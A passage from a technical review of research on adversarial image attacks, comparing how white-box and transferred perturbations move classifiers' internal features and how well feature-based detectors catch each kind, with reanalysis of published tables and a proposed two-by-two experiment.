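| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 84.1% / 91.5% | 42.5% / 75.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 76.2% / 80.8% | 37.7% / 55.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 47.8% / 80.6% | 2.3% / 2.6% |

On ImageNet, the attack caused most images to be misclassified, but almost never as the intended class. Hitting one class among 1,000 is harder than hitting one among ten, but the gap also suggests that the two networks were more alike in what moves an image out of its class than in what moves it into a chosen one.

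Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that perturbing features in one network perturbs the same features in others, but they inferred this from the labels ResNet-50 predicted and did not measure its activations. Their analysis of layers covers the source network and the images. The best layer to attack was deep in DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, in the middle of VGG-19, and in the early-to-middle part of DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Changing the target model barely affected the pattern across layers, so an attacker can find a good layer by testing on their own network. On CIFAR-10, the good layers separated the classes well, and attacks on them tended to change the pixels less in Euclidean distance. Two attacks with the same $L_\infty$ budget can therefore differ in $L_2$ length because they aim at different layers.

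The Intermediate Level Attack starts from a finished adversarial example. Huang, Katsman and colleagues, in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, also from 2019, take an image $x'$ made by an ordinary attack and record its feature displacement $\Delta'$ at one layer of the source. They then search, within the same pixel budget, for a new image whose displacement $\Delta''$ at that layer maximises

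$$\Delta'' \cdot \Delta'$$

This product grows when $\Delta''$ turns toward $\Delta'$ or gets longer. The attack can therefore turn $\Delta''$ somewhat away from the original direction if that makes it longer. The budget prevents such growth in the pixels, but it doesn't directly limit the length of a displacement in a hidden layer.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues measured the ratio $\|\Delta''\|/\|\Delta'\|$ at every layer of a ResNet-18. The ratio peaked at the attacked layer for some choices of layer, and the latest layer that still produced a peak was the best one for transfer. At that layer, the attack had these effects:

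| Network | Accuracy after momentum attack | Accuracy after Intermediate Level Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (the source) | 5.7% | 11.3% |
| SENet-18 | 33.8% | 30.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 45.1% | 37.7% |

The new images fooled their source network less often and the other networks more often. Huang and colleagues explain the choice of layer by two opposing effects. In later layers, the ordinary attack better indicates the direction that fools many networks. But in the last few layers, the source's decision boundary is nearly linear, unlike the boundary that different networks share, so following it closely no longer helps.

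An attack designed for transfer moved the features of its source model, ResNet-18, further than an ordinary white-box attack did, although it was worse at fooling that network. An ordinary white-box attack therefore doesn't move features as far as possible within a pixel budget, which agrees with Ganeshan and colleagues' results for feature disruption. This only partly contradicts the expectation that white-box attacks move features furthest, because both sets of images were white-box for ResNet-18. Huang and colleagues recorded only accuracy in the other networks, so it remains open whether a transferred image can move a target's features further than the target's own white-box attack does.

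They also measured the cosine between two displacements in ResNet-18's features, one caused by an ordinary attack on ResNet-18 and the other by an attack intended to fool many networks at once. The cosine rose with depth, so the two attacks moved the features in more similar directions in late layers than in early ones. If the same holds for transferred images, their direction should differ from that of white-box images more in early layers than in late ones. This evidence is indirect, because an attack on many networks is partly white-box if ResNet-18 is among them.

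Most of this work uses convolutional source models. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) instead attacks the features of vision transformers trained without labels, and argues that existing feature-level attacks cannot take full advantage of the transformer architecture. It too reports transfer results as fooling rates.

### One record of both source and target layers

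*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* comes closest to the missing comparison. For VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, it trains small auxiliary networks to read a layer's activations and estimate the probability that the image belongs to a given class. The attack raises the probability of the intended class $c$ at a chosen layer of the source. One version also rewards displacement, measured relative to the length of the clean features:

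$$\max_\delta\; p\big(c \mid \phi_l(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|\phi_l(x+\delta)-\phi_l(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_2}$$

Adding the displacement term, with a weight $\eta$ of only one millionth, raised success at the intended class from 18.1% to 30.9% when DenseNet-121 was the source and ResNet-50 the target. A momentum attack on the class scores reached 2.2%. Such a small weight probably matters because the attack uses the sign of the gradient. Once the probability is close to 1, its gradient nearly vanishes, and the displacement term can determine the direction of the remaining steps. If so, continuing to push the source's features away from their starting point helps an attack transfer even after the probability at the source layer is close to 1.

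The paper also uses the auxiliary networks to measure disruption in the target, which it defines as how much the perturbation raises the estimated probability of the intended class at each layer. All three networks serve as both sources and targets, with a budget of 16/255 throughout, so the data include white-box and transferred images from the same attack, measured in the same network.

The attacks on class scores disrupted the source model's last layers most, but not necessarily the target's. Attacks on the best intermediate layers caused high disruption throughout both models. The largest increase in any target layer was about 80 percentage points when the images came from DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50, and about 40 when they came from VGG-19, the source whose attacks transferred worst.

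A late-layer peak appears under white-box attack and fades under transfer. This difference may reflect only how often the attacks succeeded, rather than a distinct effect on the target model's features. The white-box images were optimised to succeed, whereas most of the transferred images failed to make the target choose the intended class. Transferred attacks on the class scores succeeded at most 2.9% of the time in the test with all 1,000 classes.

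Disruption also doesn't measure how far features move, so an attack with low disruption can still move them a long way in another direction. Attacks on the earliest layers caused many errors in the target models but did little to raise the intended class's probability in deep layers. The features must have moved enough to change the answer, but toward other classes.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (Wan, Deng and Wang, 2025) also examines activations inside a target model. An adversarial image computed on Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled a defended Inception-v3 only after it was rotated by one degree. Activations in the target's first convolutional layer differed visibly between the two versions, mainly along contours. But rotating a clean image also moves its edges, and the comparison doesn't include a clean image, so we can't tell how much of the change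 this effect explains. The comparison also shows only the 16 channels that changed most. It shows that early features respond to rotation, but not how a transferred perturbation differs from a white-box one.

### Does the target's representation follow the source's?

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether an attack that gives two images similar features in the source's last hidden layer also gives them similar features in the target's. They took 10 guide images and 990 starting images from ImageNet, all from different classes, and perturbed every starting image toward every guide, producing 9,900 attacked images per source. Each attack used a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 16/255, and minimised the Euclidean distance between the source's features for the attacked image and for the guide.

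They then fed the attacked images and the guides to other networks, the targets, and compared features there directly by measuring the cosine similarity between each attacked image and its guide in the target's last hidden layer.

The ResNet-50 sources differed in their training. One was ordinary. For the others, Springer and colleagues used existing pre-trained networks that had learned to resist attacks of up to a given $L_2$ size, from 0.01 to 5. In a separate test, they attacked 1,000 images to make each one look like a chosen class:

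| Target | Cosine with guide, source robustness 0 / 0.1 / 1 / 5 | Chosen class reached, source robustness 0 / 0.1 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 / 0.73 / 0.68 / 0.58 | 77.9% / 84.0% / 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 0.33 / 0.53 / 0.49 / 0.33 | 40.0% / 78.8% / 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 0.28 / 0.50 / 0.48 / 0.32 | 15.3% / 64.5% / 59.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.07 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.09 | 3.9% / 33.4% / 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.59 / 0.61 / 0.57 | 0.4% / 11.2% / 26.7% |

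Slightly robust sources raised both measures for every target in the table, but very robust sources did worse than slightly robust ones. The similarity peaked at a source robustness of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 for convolutional networks and roughly 0.5 to 1 for the transformers.

Springer and colleagues explain this by the patterns each network uses. Ordinary networks rely partly on fragile patterns, which may differ between networks, so an attack on an ordinary source can exploit that source's patterns and leave the target's features largely unaligned with the guide. Training against small attacks makes the source rely on more robust patterns that the other networks also use. Training against large attacks goes too far, because the source then stops using many of the fragile patterns that ordinary targets still depend on, and the attack doesn't need to change them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are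 Not So Weird* had already proposed that robust features are more universal.

Part of the fall at high robustness could have a simpler cause. The test assumes that the attacked image matches the guide in the source model, but a very robust source's features are harder to change, so the match may have been poorer there and therefore in the target too.

The cosines can be compared only within a row. With an ordinary source, CLIP's cosine with the guide was 0.53, but it chose the intended class only 0.4% of the time. ViT-B/32 chose the intended class up to 36.0% of the time, though its cosine never rose above 0.21. Unrelated images can have a high cosine if, for example, all of a network's features are positive. The results have no baseline for unperturbed pairs, so it is unclear how much of the 0.53 comes from the attack. The rise from 0.07 to 0.20 in ViT-B/32 doesn't have this problem, because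 the guides and starting images are the same for every source. The rise is still modest, since a cosine of 0.20 leaves the attacked image's features about 78 degrees from the guide's.

Springer and colleagues infer from the low similarities for ordinary sources that the target's individual features are "not substantially perturbed". The measurement does not establish this, because it compares the attacked image with the guide, whose features the attacker was trying to match, rather than with the clean starting image. Features can move a long way and still end up far from the guide's. Measuring how far they moved would require feeding the 990 starting images to the targets as well and subtracting their features from those of the attacked images. Springer and colleagues also did not run the same attack on the targets themselves, so the table has no white-box value to compare with 0.07 or 0.20.

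### Similar features as a predictor of transfer

If transfer depends on shared features, networks that represent clean images similarly should be more vulnerable to attacks crafted on each other. Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, report a moderate correlation of 0.56 between representational similarity and transfer success, but their data do not support that finding.

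One study ran clean images from three datasets through five convolutional networks. For each pair of source and target networks, it used UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together, to draw a two-dimensional map of the source's features, then placed the target's features on the same map. It compared the two sets of points by their Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. The distance was scaled so that 1 means the least overlap. The study then attacked each target with FGSM images from the source, at a budget of about 8/255.

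The actual correlation between this distance and the target's accuracy after the attack is −0.56. According to the paper's methods section, lower accuracy means a more successful attack. By that definition, attacks did better where the features overlapped less. This is the opposite of the stated conclusion, which follows only if high accuracy counts as success, as it does in a figure caption.

Differences between the datasets produce most of the correlation. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, distances were often large and accuracy fell as low as 6%. On SI-Score, which places objects on varied backgrounds, most distances were small and accuracy stayed between 79% and 97%. When calculated within each dataset from the published values, the correlation is about −0.14 on Fashion-MNIST, close to zero on a set of aerial photographs, and 0.39 on SI-Score. A positive value means that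 attacks worked better where features overlapped more, so only SI-Score fits the hypothesis, and it contributes only 17 pairs. These values don't measure displacement, because all the features come from clean images.

### Same mistake or different mistake

Recording which wrong class the target chooses gives some information about direction. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) used images that both models classified correctly when clean and that the source misclassified after the attack. If the source classifies an attacked image of a cat as a dog, the target makes the same mistake if it predicts "dog" and a different mistake if it predicts "frog".

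One study ran FGSM-type and PGD attacks with an $L_2$ budget on 2,000 images from each of three ten-class datasets. The targets included networks with other architectures, retrained copies of the source model and earlier versions of it. Most of the targets' errors were the same mistake the source model made. Across targets, the share of images that caused the same mistake was strongly correlated with the share that caused any mistake, with correlations above 0.99.

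On STL-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, single-step targeted attacks caused even networks with the same architecture and initial weights to make different mistakes on about 20% of images. Larger perturbations caused the networks to make the same mistake on more images, but did not reduce how often their mistakes differed.

Waseda and colleagues explain both outcomes by extending Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust patterns. A perturbation may add some evidence for "dog" and some for "frog". If the source model gives more weight to the dog evidence and the target gives more to the frog evidence, they make different mistakes on the same image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that such patterns are useful to models trained with one kind of objective but not to models trained with other kinds, and that adversarial examples hardly transfer between,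 for instance, supervised and contrastive learning. This fits Springer and colleagues' results on CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions. Adversarial examples from an ordinary supervised source almost never made CLIP choose the intended class, while those from a source with more robust features did so about a quarter of the time.

Different answers require different displacements, at least in the last hidden layer. There, each class score is a linear function of the features, $z_c = w_c\cdot\phi + b_c$. Suppose that two attacked versions of one photograph make the target answer "dog" and "frog", and that they displace its features by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. The dog score is the higher of the two in the first case and the lower in the second. Subtracting one inequality from the other removes the constants and the clean features:

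$$(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{frog}})\cdot(\Delta_1 - \Delta_2) > 0$$

The displacements must therefore differ along the direction that separates dogs from frogs, though the difference may be tiny if both images end near the boundary between those classes. Two images that the model labels "dog" can still differ greatly in directions that don't affect the scores.

Waseda and colleagues count a "same mistake" when two models give the same wrong answer to one adversarial image. Comparing feature displacement requires two images, one white-box and one transferred, in a single model, and these can move its features differently even when the transfer counts as a same mistake. Suppose an attack on model A makes it classify a cat as a dog, and model B also answers "dog". If an untargeted attack on B makes it classify the same cat as a frog, the transferred and white-box images push B's features toward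 different classes. A comparison of directions should therefore give both attacks the same intended class and check which class the target assigns to each image.

### The missing two-by-two measurement

None of these studies measures how far the same white-box and transferred images displace the features of both a ResNet and a vision transformer. To do so, a researcher would compute one set of adversarial images on the ResNet and another on the transformer, starting from the same clean photographs. Both sets would then go through both models. At each layer, the average lengths of the displacements form a table with two rows and two columns. Here is one with made-up values:

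| Images computed on | Displacement in the ResNet | Displacement in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 10 (white-box) | 4 (transferred) |
| Transformer | 12 (transferred) | 8 (white-box) |

The transferred images move the features further than the white-box images do in the ResNet's column, but less far in the transformer's column. In both columns, images made on the transformer cause longer displacements than images made on the ResNet. A researcher who saw only the ResNet's column might conclude that transfer itself increases displacement, when the transformer may just produce stronger perturbations.

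The full table can separate the two effects. Let $D_{AB}$ be the average displacement that images computed on model A cause in model B, with R for the ResNet and V for the vision transformer. The white-box effect is then

$$\omega = \sqrt{\frac{D_{RR}\,D_{VV}}{D_{VR}\,D_{RV}}} = \sqrt{\frac{10 \times 8}{12 \times 4}} \approx 1.29$$

If one source's images move features further in both models by the same factor, that factor cancels, as does any difference in scale between the two feature spaces. A value of 1 means no white-box effect. In the example, computing an image on the model that receives it increases displacement by an average of about 29% across the two models. The two columns still need to be reported separately, because opposite effects in the two models could average to 1.

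The two models' layers don't have to correspond exactly, because each column covers only one model. A researcher could take the outputs of the ResNet's four stages and the class and patch tokens after each of the transformer's 12 layers. However, calculating $\omega$ requires pairing layers across the models, such as the last hidden layer of each.

For a fair comparison, both sets of images need the same attack, number of steps, budget and intended class. The researcher should also record the $L_2$ length of each perturbation and include random noise of equal length. One table would cover all the images, and a second would include only photographs for which the model assigns both the white-box and transferred versions to the intended class. These photographs are unusually easy to attack, but they show whether a difference remains when both attacks succeed.

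To compare directions, the researcher would compute the cosine between each photograph's white-box and transferred displacements in each model. The baseline would be the cosine between displacements from two white-box runs on the same photograph. If the first cosine is no lower than the baseline, the transferred displacement differs in direction from a white-box displacement no more than two white-box displacements differ from each other.

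An experiment with only one ResNet and one transformer cannot show whether a white-box effect depends on using the attacked model itself or just a model of the same kind. It would help to also generate adversarial images on a second ResNet, trained from another random seed. If these images displace the first ResNet's features as far as white-box images do, sharing an architecture and training data is enough. If the displacement is closer to that of the transformer's images, access to the exact parameters matters.

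## Detection experiments that compare the two kinds of attack

Detectors offer indirect evidence about how attacks move a model's internal features. If a detector that uses those features finds white-box attacks much more easily than transferred ones, the two kinds of attack probably change the features differently. The usual measure of detection is the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% is chance.

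### One attack from two sources

The most closely matched comparison is in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chen and Wu, 2022). Chen and Wu attacked three convolutional networks that classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. In one dataset, ERN, the networks predict whether a person has just received good or bad feedback. In the other, MI, they predict which of four movements a person is imagining.

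Both attacks used FGSM with the same $L_\infty$ budget, and their perturbations had nearly the same $L_2$ length. For the transferred attack, Chen and Wu trained a source model on another person's recordings, which they labeled with the target model's outputs. Under Suya and colleagues' classification, this is a hybrid attack, although the attacker never uses the target model to refine the perturbation itself.

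Three detectors read the target's last layer. Two use the LID and Mahalanobis scores. The third, Bayesian uncertainty, runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. These are the AUCs on the ERN data when source and target were both EEGNet, a small network designed for EEG:

| Detector | White-box | Transferred, detector trained on transferred attacks | Transferred, detector trained on white-box attacks |
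|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 96.5% | 77.1% | 75.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.6% | 50.6% | 52.2% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 91.8% | 61.1% | 39.3% |

All three detectors did worse on the transferred attack than on the white-box one. Chen and Wu also found that many AUCs fell below 50% when detectors trained on white-box attacks were tested on transferred ones. They inferred that the two kinds of example have quite different distributions.

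The LID row does not fit that inference well. Each detector here produces a single score, so training mostly determines whether high or low values count as suspicious. LID's AUC barely depends on which attack supplied the training examples, so both attacks must shift LID in the same direction. White-box and transferred attacks apparently shifted the network's Bayesian uncertainty in opposite directions, however. Reversing that detector's scores would change its AUC from 39.3% to 60.7%, almost exactly what it achieved when trained on transferred attacks.

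However, this reversal also occurs without transfer. When Chen and Wu tested the same FGSM-trained uncertainty detector on white-box Carlini-Wagner examples, its AUC was even lower, at 30.8%. Those perturbations were about a tenth as long as the FGSM ones. A plausible explanation is that white-box FGSM pushes a recording deep into the wrong class, where the network's predictions are consistent, while Carlini-Wagner and many transferred attacks leave it near the boundary, where the predictions vary.

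### Failed attacks counted as missed attacks

A more basic problem with the table is that Chen and Wu selected the two sets of attacks differently. They kept only successful attacks for the white-box tests, but for the transferred tests they kept every recording that the target had classified correctly when clean, whether or not the attack worked. They acknowledge that the transferred attacks may have been harder to detect because they were weaker.

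Let $s$ be the share of transferred attacks that succeed. If successes and failures are compared with the same clean inputs, the overall AUC is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{all}} = s\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{success}} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{failure}}$$

Suppose a detector has an AUC of 95% on successful attacks of both kinds. All the white-box attacks succeed, but only 30% of the transferred ones do, and the detector's AUC on the failures is 55%. The AUC for transferred attacks is then

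$$0.3 \times 95 + 0.7 \times 55 = 67$$

The detector finds successful attacks equally well whether the attacker computed them on the target network or on a different one. It detects 95% of white-box attacks and 67% of transferred attacks overall, but the 28-point gap comes entirely from attacks that did not fool the network. The gap is therefore not evidence that successful transferred attacks leave a fainter trace.

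Chen and Wu's accuracy figures make it possible to check how much this matters. EEGNet classified 65.9% of the clean ERN recordings correctly and 13.5% of those attacked from another EEGNet. At least 79% of the attacks on correctly classified recordings must therefore have succeeded. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

| Source and target (ERN data) | Estimated success | LID | Mahalanobis |
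|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet to EEGNet | 79% | 77.1% | 50.6% |
| EEGNet to DeepCNN | 59% | 76.0% | 49.9% |
| ShallowCNN to ShallowCNN | 49% | 71.2% | 48.5% |
| EEGNet to ShallowCNN | 20% | 63.2% | 52.7% |
| ShallowCNN to EEGNet | 12% | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| ShallowCNN to DeepCNN | 10% | 57.3% | 51.2% |

LID's AUC falls steadily as the success rate falls. A straight line fitted to these six points would give an AUC of about 56% if every attack failed and 86% if every attack succeeded. LID's white-box AUCs on the three targets were between 89.5% and 96.5%, so failed attacks explain most of LID's apparent difficulty with transferred examples, though perhaps not all of it.

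Failed attacks can't account for the Mahalanobis detector's overall AUC of 50.6% on transferred attacks. Since 79% of the attacks succeeded, the AUC on the successful ones was at most about 64%, and it was that high only if the detector ranked every failed attack below every clean recording. If the AUC on the failed attacks was about 50%, the AUC on the successful ones was too. The white-box AUC was 93.6%, so the same attack, with the same budget and nearly the same length, was clearly detectable when computed on the target but almost undetectable when computed on a similar network. The detector's training set doesn't explain the low AUC on transferred attacks either, because it was close to 50% with both kinds of training.

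The finding is still narrow. On the MI data, the Mahalanobis AUC for EEGNet fell only from 92.0% to 80.7% when the attacks came from another EEGNet, and Bayesian uncertainty did slightly better on transferred attacks than on white-box ones. The last layer is also closely tied to the class scores, so the Mahalanobis detector may have responded mainly to how strongly those scores favored the wrong class. Successful transferred attacks may have produced a weaker preference for the wrong class.

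### Carlini-Wagner attacks at different confidence levels

A large gap in detection rates between white-box and transferred attacks can be uninformative when almost all the transferred attacks fail. Lu and colleagues trained LID detectors on white-box attacks, then tested them on white-box images and on images computed on another network. For Carlini-Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to 0, the detector flagged 89% of white-box images and 1% of transferred ones. But the target network still classified 96% of the transferred images correctly, so very few of them were successful attacks.

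Their results also include the share of transferred images that the target classified correctly and the detector did not flag, which makes it possible to separate successful attacks from failed ones. At $\kappa = 20$ on CIFAR-10, for example, the target classified 90.95% of transferred images correctly, and 79.49% were both correctly classified and unflagged. The difference, 11.46%, is the share that were failed attacks the detector flagged. The detector flagged 16.05% of all images, so the other 4.59% were successful attacks. Successful attacks made up 9.05% of all images, so the detector caught about half of them.

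| Dataset and $\kappa$ | White-box caught | All transferred caught | Transferred that fooled the target | Caught among those successes | Caught among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 89% | 1% | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 65% | 10% | 5% | 44% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20 | 43% | 16% | 9% | 51% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, 30 | 43% | 17% | 12% | 44% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 40% | 18% | 16% | 38% | 14% |
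| MNIST, 10 | 54% | 39% | 10% | 41% | 39% |
| MNIST, 20 | 37% | 35% | 42% | 32% | 37% |
| MNIST, 30 | 31% | 38% | 77% | 34% | 53% |
| MNIST, 40 | 49% | 36% | 95% | 35% | 56% |

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught successful transferred images about as often as white-box ones once $\kappa$ reached 20. The rates differed at $\kappa = 0$ and $\kappa = 10$, but each of those settings had very few successes, at most about 55 images.

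On MNIST at $\kappa = 30$, the detector caught 31% of white-box images and 38% of transferred ones, the reverse of the usual order. Failed attacks cause most of this reversal too. The detector flagged more than half of the failed attacks but only a third of the successful ones, so counting the failures made transferred attacks look easier to detect. Including failed attacks can therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

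At $\kappa = 40$ on MNIST, nearly all the transferred attacks succeeded, but the detector caught 35% of them, compared with 49% of the white-box attacks. Lu and colleagues also tested the elastic-net attack, a relative of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises the $L_1$ size of the perturbation. At the same confidence, 98% of its transferred images succeeded. The detector caught 31% of these, compared with 46% to 49% of white-box images, depending on the rule used to select the final image. Too few transferred attacks failed to explain a gap of this size. Lu and colleagues do not report the perturbations' lengths, so a difference in size could still contribute.

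Confidence is a separate confound. On CIFAR-10, detection of white-box images fell from 89% to 43% as $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 20, even though the source model stayed the same. Comparing low-confidence white-box images with high-confidence transferred ones could therefore produce a gap of more than 40 points from confidence alone. The attack algorithm also affects detection. At $\kappa = 0$, the detector detected 89% of white-box Carlini-Wagner images but only 43% of white-box elastic-net images under one selection rule.

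### Eight detectors on the same attacks

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) compares eight detectors on four image datasets. The researchers computed the transferred attacks, which they call gray-box, on surrogate models trained for the same task. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate had the target's architecture plus one dropout layer, which randomly switches off units during training.

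The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 attacks that four of the detectors caught, first for white-box and then for transferred images. FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD used an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Attack | LID | Density and uncertainty | Feature squeezing | Pixel statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94 / 3 | 92 / 2 | 8 / 46 | 57 / 51 |
| Iterated FGSM | 88 / 4 | 84 / 3 | 9 / 54 | 52 / 27 |
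| FGSM | 53 / 49 | 35 / 50 | 29 / 42 | 88 / 87 |
| Carlini-Wagner ($L_\infty$) | 65 / 63 | 21 / 29 | 56 / 30 | 27 / 60 |
| DeepFool | 64 / 88 | 54 / 84 | 39 / 43 | 50 / 50 |

The density and uncertainty detector combines Bayesian uncertainty with an estimate of how common an image's features are among clean images. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for instance by smoothing it, and checks whether the network's prediction changes. The pixel-statistics detector doesn't use the network.

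For PGD, LID fell from 94% to 3%, while the pixel-statistics detector fell only from 57% to 51%. The two sets of images were much alike by the pixel-statistics measure, so the drop in LID probably comes from how the network processed them. The source had nearly the same architecture as the target, so the white-box trace apparently depended on the target's particular weights, not just on its architecture.

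Failed attacks alone probably don't explain the collapse. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe the attacks they tested as successful, but they do not report transfer success rates or specify which model the attacks had to fool. If LID caught successful transferred PGD images as often as white-box ones, no more than 3% of the transferred images could have succeeded. Such a low rate seems very unlikely when the source model is so similar.

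A more serious limitation is that Aldahdooh and colleagues trained the LID detector separately for each white-box attack and apparently did not retrain it for the transferred tests, since they list the same false-positive rates for both. Transferred PGD may therefore have left a different trace that a detector trained on transferred images would have found. This weakens any claim that transferred attacks are undetectable, but not the evidence that the two traces differ.

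Feature squeezing's detection rate changed in the opposite direction, from 8% on white-box PGD images to 46% on transferred ones. A white-box attack with many steps may push an image so far into the wrong class that mild smoothing doesn't change the prediction, which would agree with Malik and colleagues' finding that white-box images on CLIP are unusually stable under weak noise. A transferred image may stop closer to the boundary, where smoothing can still change the prediction. If so, transferred images have more normal LID scores because they moved less far into the wrong class, which also makes them easier to detect with feature squeezing.

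LID shows no such contrast for FGSM, the single-step attack. Its detection rate fell only from 53% for white-box images to 49% for transferred ones. For DeepFool, which searches for the nearest class boundary, LID's detection rate was higher for transferred images than for white-box ones. Perturbation size may explain this. DeepFool has no fixed budget, so if Aldahdooh and colleagues kept only the images that fooled the target, they would have kept mostly those with larger perturbations. Results from MagNet, another of the eight detectors, support this explanation. MagNet does not use the target's features but flags images that a separately trained network cannot reconstruct accurately, and its detection rate for DeepFool rose from 57% to 90%.

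LID also caught fewer transferred PGD images than white-box ones when the source model was less similar to the target. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the source was a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-201. LID caught 91% of white-box PGD images at a budget of 8/255 and 8% of transferred ones. The difference was smaller on two sets of digit images. Detection fell from 56% to 35% on house numbers at the same budget, and from 79% to 73% on MNIST at 32/255.

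### Testing images in batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test images in batches rather than one at a time. Their tests check whether the target's features have the same distribution in a batch of incoming images as in a set of clean reference images. A test's power is the share of attacked batches it flags while keeping false alarms at a chosen low rate.

An existing test called SAMMD looks mainly for a shift in the average features. Zhou and colleagues applied it to ResNet-18's features on CIFAR-10, using batches of 50 attacked images and a budget of 4/255. They computed the images on ResNet-18 itself, on two wider residual networks and on Swin, a transformer:

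| Images computed on | AutoAttack | PGD | Iterated FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (white-box) | 0.995 | 0.562 | 0.689 | 0.434 | 0.610 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.387 | 0.319 | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.769 |
| WideResNet-70 | 0.398 | 0.199 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.792 |
| Swin | 0.365 | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.279 | 0.600 |

As with LID on CIFAR-10, the difference depends on the attack. For all four multi-step attacks, transferred images produced a less detectable shift in the average features. For FGSM, images from the wide convolutional networks were easier to detect than ResNet-18's own, and images from Swin, a transformer, were about as easy. For PGD and iterated FGSM, Swin's images produced a more detectable shift than those from either wide network.

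Some source models may produce perturbations that are harder to detect in any network's features. Zhou and colleagues' tests of the wide networks' images in those networks' own features help check this. WideResNet-70's AutoAttack images gave a power of 0.943 in its own features but only 0.398 in ResNet-18's, so they were not inherently hard to detect. WideResNet-28's PGD images, however, gave 0.367 in its own features and 0.319 in ResNet-18's. In that case, most of the gap from ResNet-18's white-box result of 0.562 may come from the source or the feature space. Separating the two would also require results for ResNet-18's images in a wide network's features, which are missing here. Even with those results, power would not measure displacement on a common scale.

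Zhou and colleagues do not report how many transferred images fooled ResNet-18. Failed attacks may have reduced the average shift, but this would explain why FGSM behaved differently only if FGSM transferred better.

The paper's own method, USAD, tests for changes in how widely the features spread and in how they respond to added noise. It detected every batch in the table, with a power of 1.000 for every attack and source. So even where the shift in the average was hard to detect, the transferred images had altered ResNet-18's features in some other way. But we can't tell from a perfect score whether white-box and transferred attacks changed the features equally, or even in the same direction.

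### Experiments that found similar detection

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each connection's strength is its weight multiplied by the activation passing through it. They keep only the connections that training barely strengthened, add them back from strongest to weakest, and record when separate parts of the graph join. Attacked images tend to produce a more scattered pattern than clean ones.

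To test transferred attacks, Goibert and colleagues computed adversarial images on control networks and fed them to target networks with the same architecture, a small convolutional network called LeNet. On MNIST and a set of clothing images, their method, LID and Mahalanobis each detected transferred attacks about as well as white-box attacks. They fitted all three detectors to clean images only, so none had learned the characteristics of either kind of attack.

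That is an advantage over Aldahdooh and colleagues' design, but the experiment's setup made similar results more likely, because the source and target were small networks of the same design, trained on simple images. Goibert and colleagues selected attacks that had fooled the source and did not check whether they fooled the target. Any failures would probably have lowered the detection of transferred attacks, which makes the similar results somewhat more convincing. Goibert and colleagues present these results only as charts and call them "quite similar".

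Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, also use a detector that represents the activations as a graph. They trained it on white-box attacks against a ResNet-20 and tested it on black-box ones, with AUCs between 99.8% and 100%. When they swapped the training and test attacks, the AUCs were between 99.9% and 100%. These scores are weaker evidence about transferred attacks than they appear, because two of the three black-box attacks, SPSA and Square, are query-based. The structure-invariant attack is the only transferred one, with an AUC of 100%.

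The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range, or about 76 grey levels, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit common in other tests. With perturbations this large, a detector could recognise both kinds of attack easily even if they affected the features very differently. The test set also seems to have been small. The reported accuracies are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 30 attacked and 30 clean images per attack.

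A third experiment shows that failed attacks can be easy to detect. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) computed Carlini-Wagner examples on a ResNet-32, optimizing them to evade the detector as well, and fed them to a ResNet-56. Fewer than half fooled the target on MNIST, yet the detector's AUC was above 95%. If that figure covers all the transferred images, the AUC on the failed ones must have been above 90%. The worked case above assumed 55%, so researchers should measure the AUC on failed attacks instead of assuming that they look clean. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15% of the examples fooled the target.

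### Changing the detector's training examples

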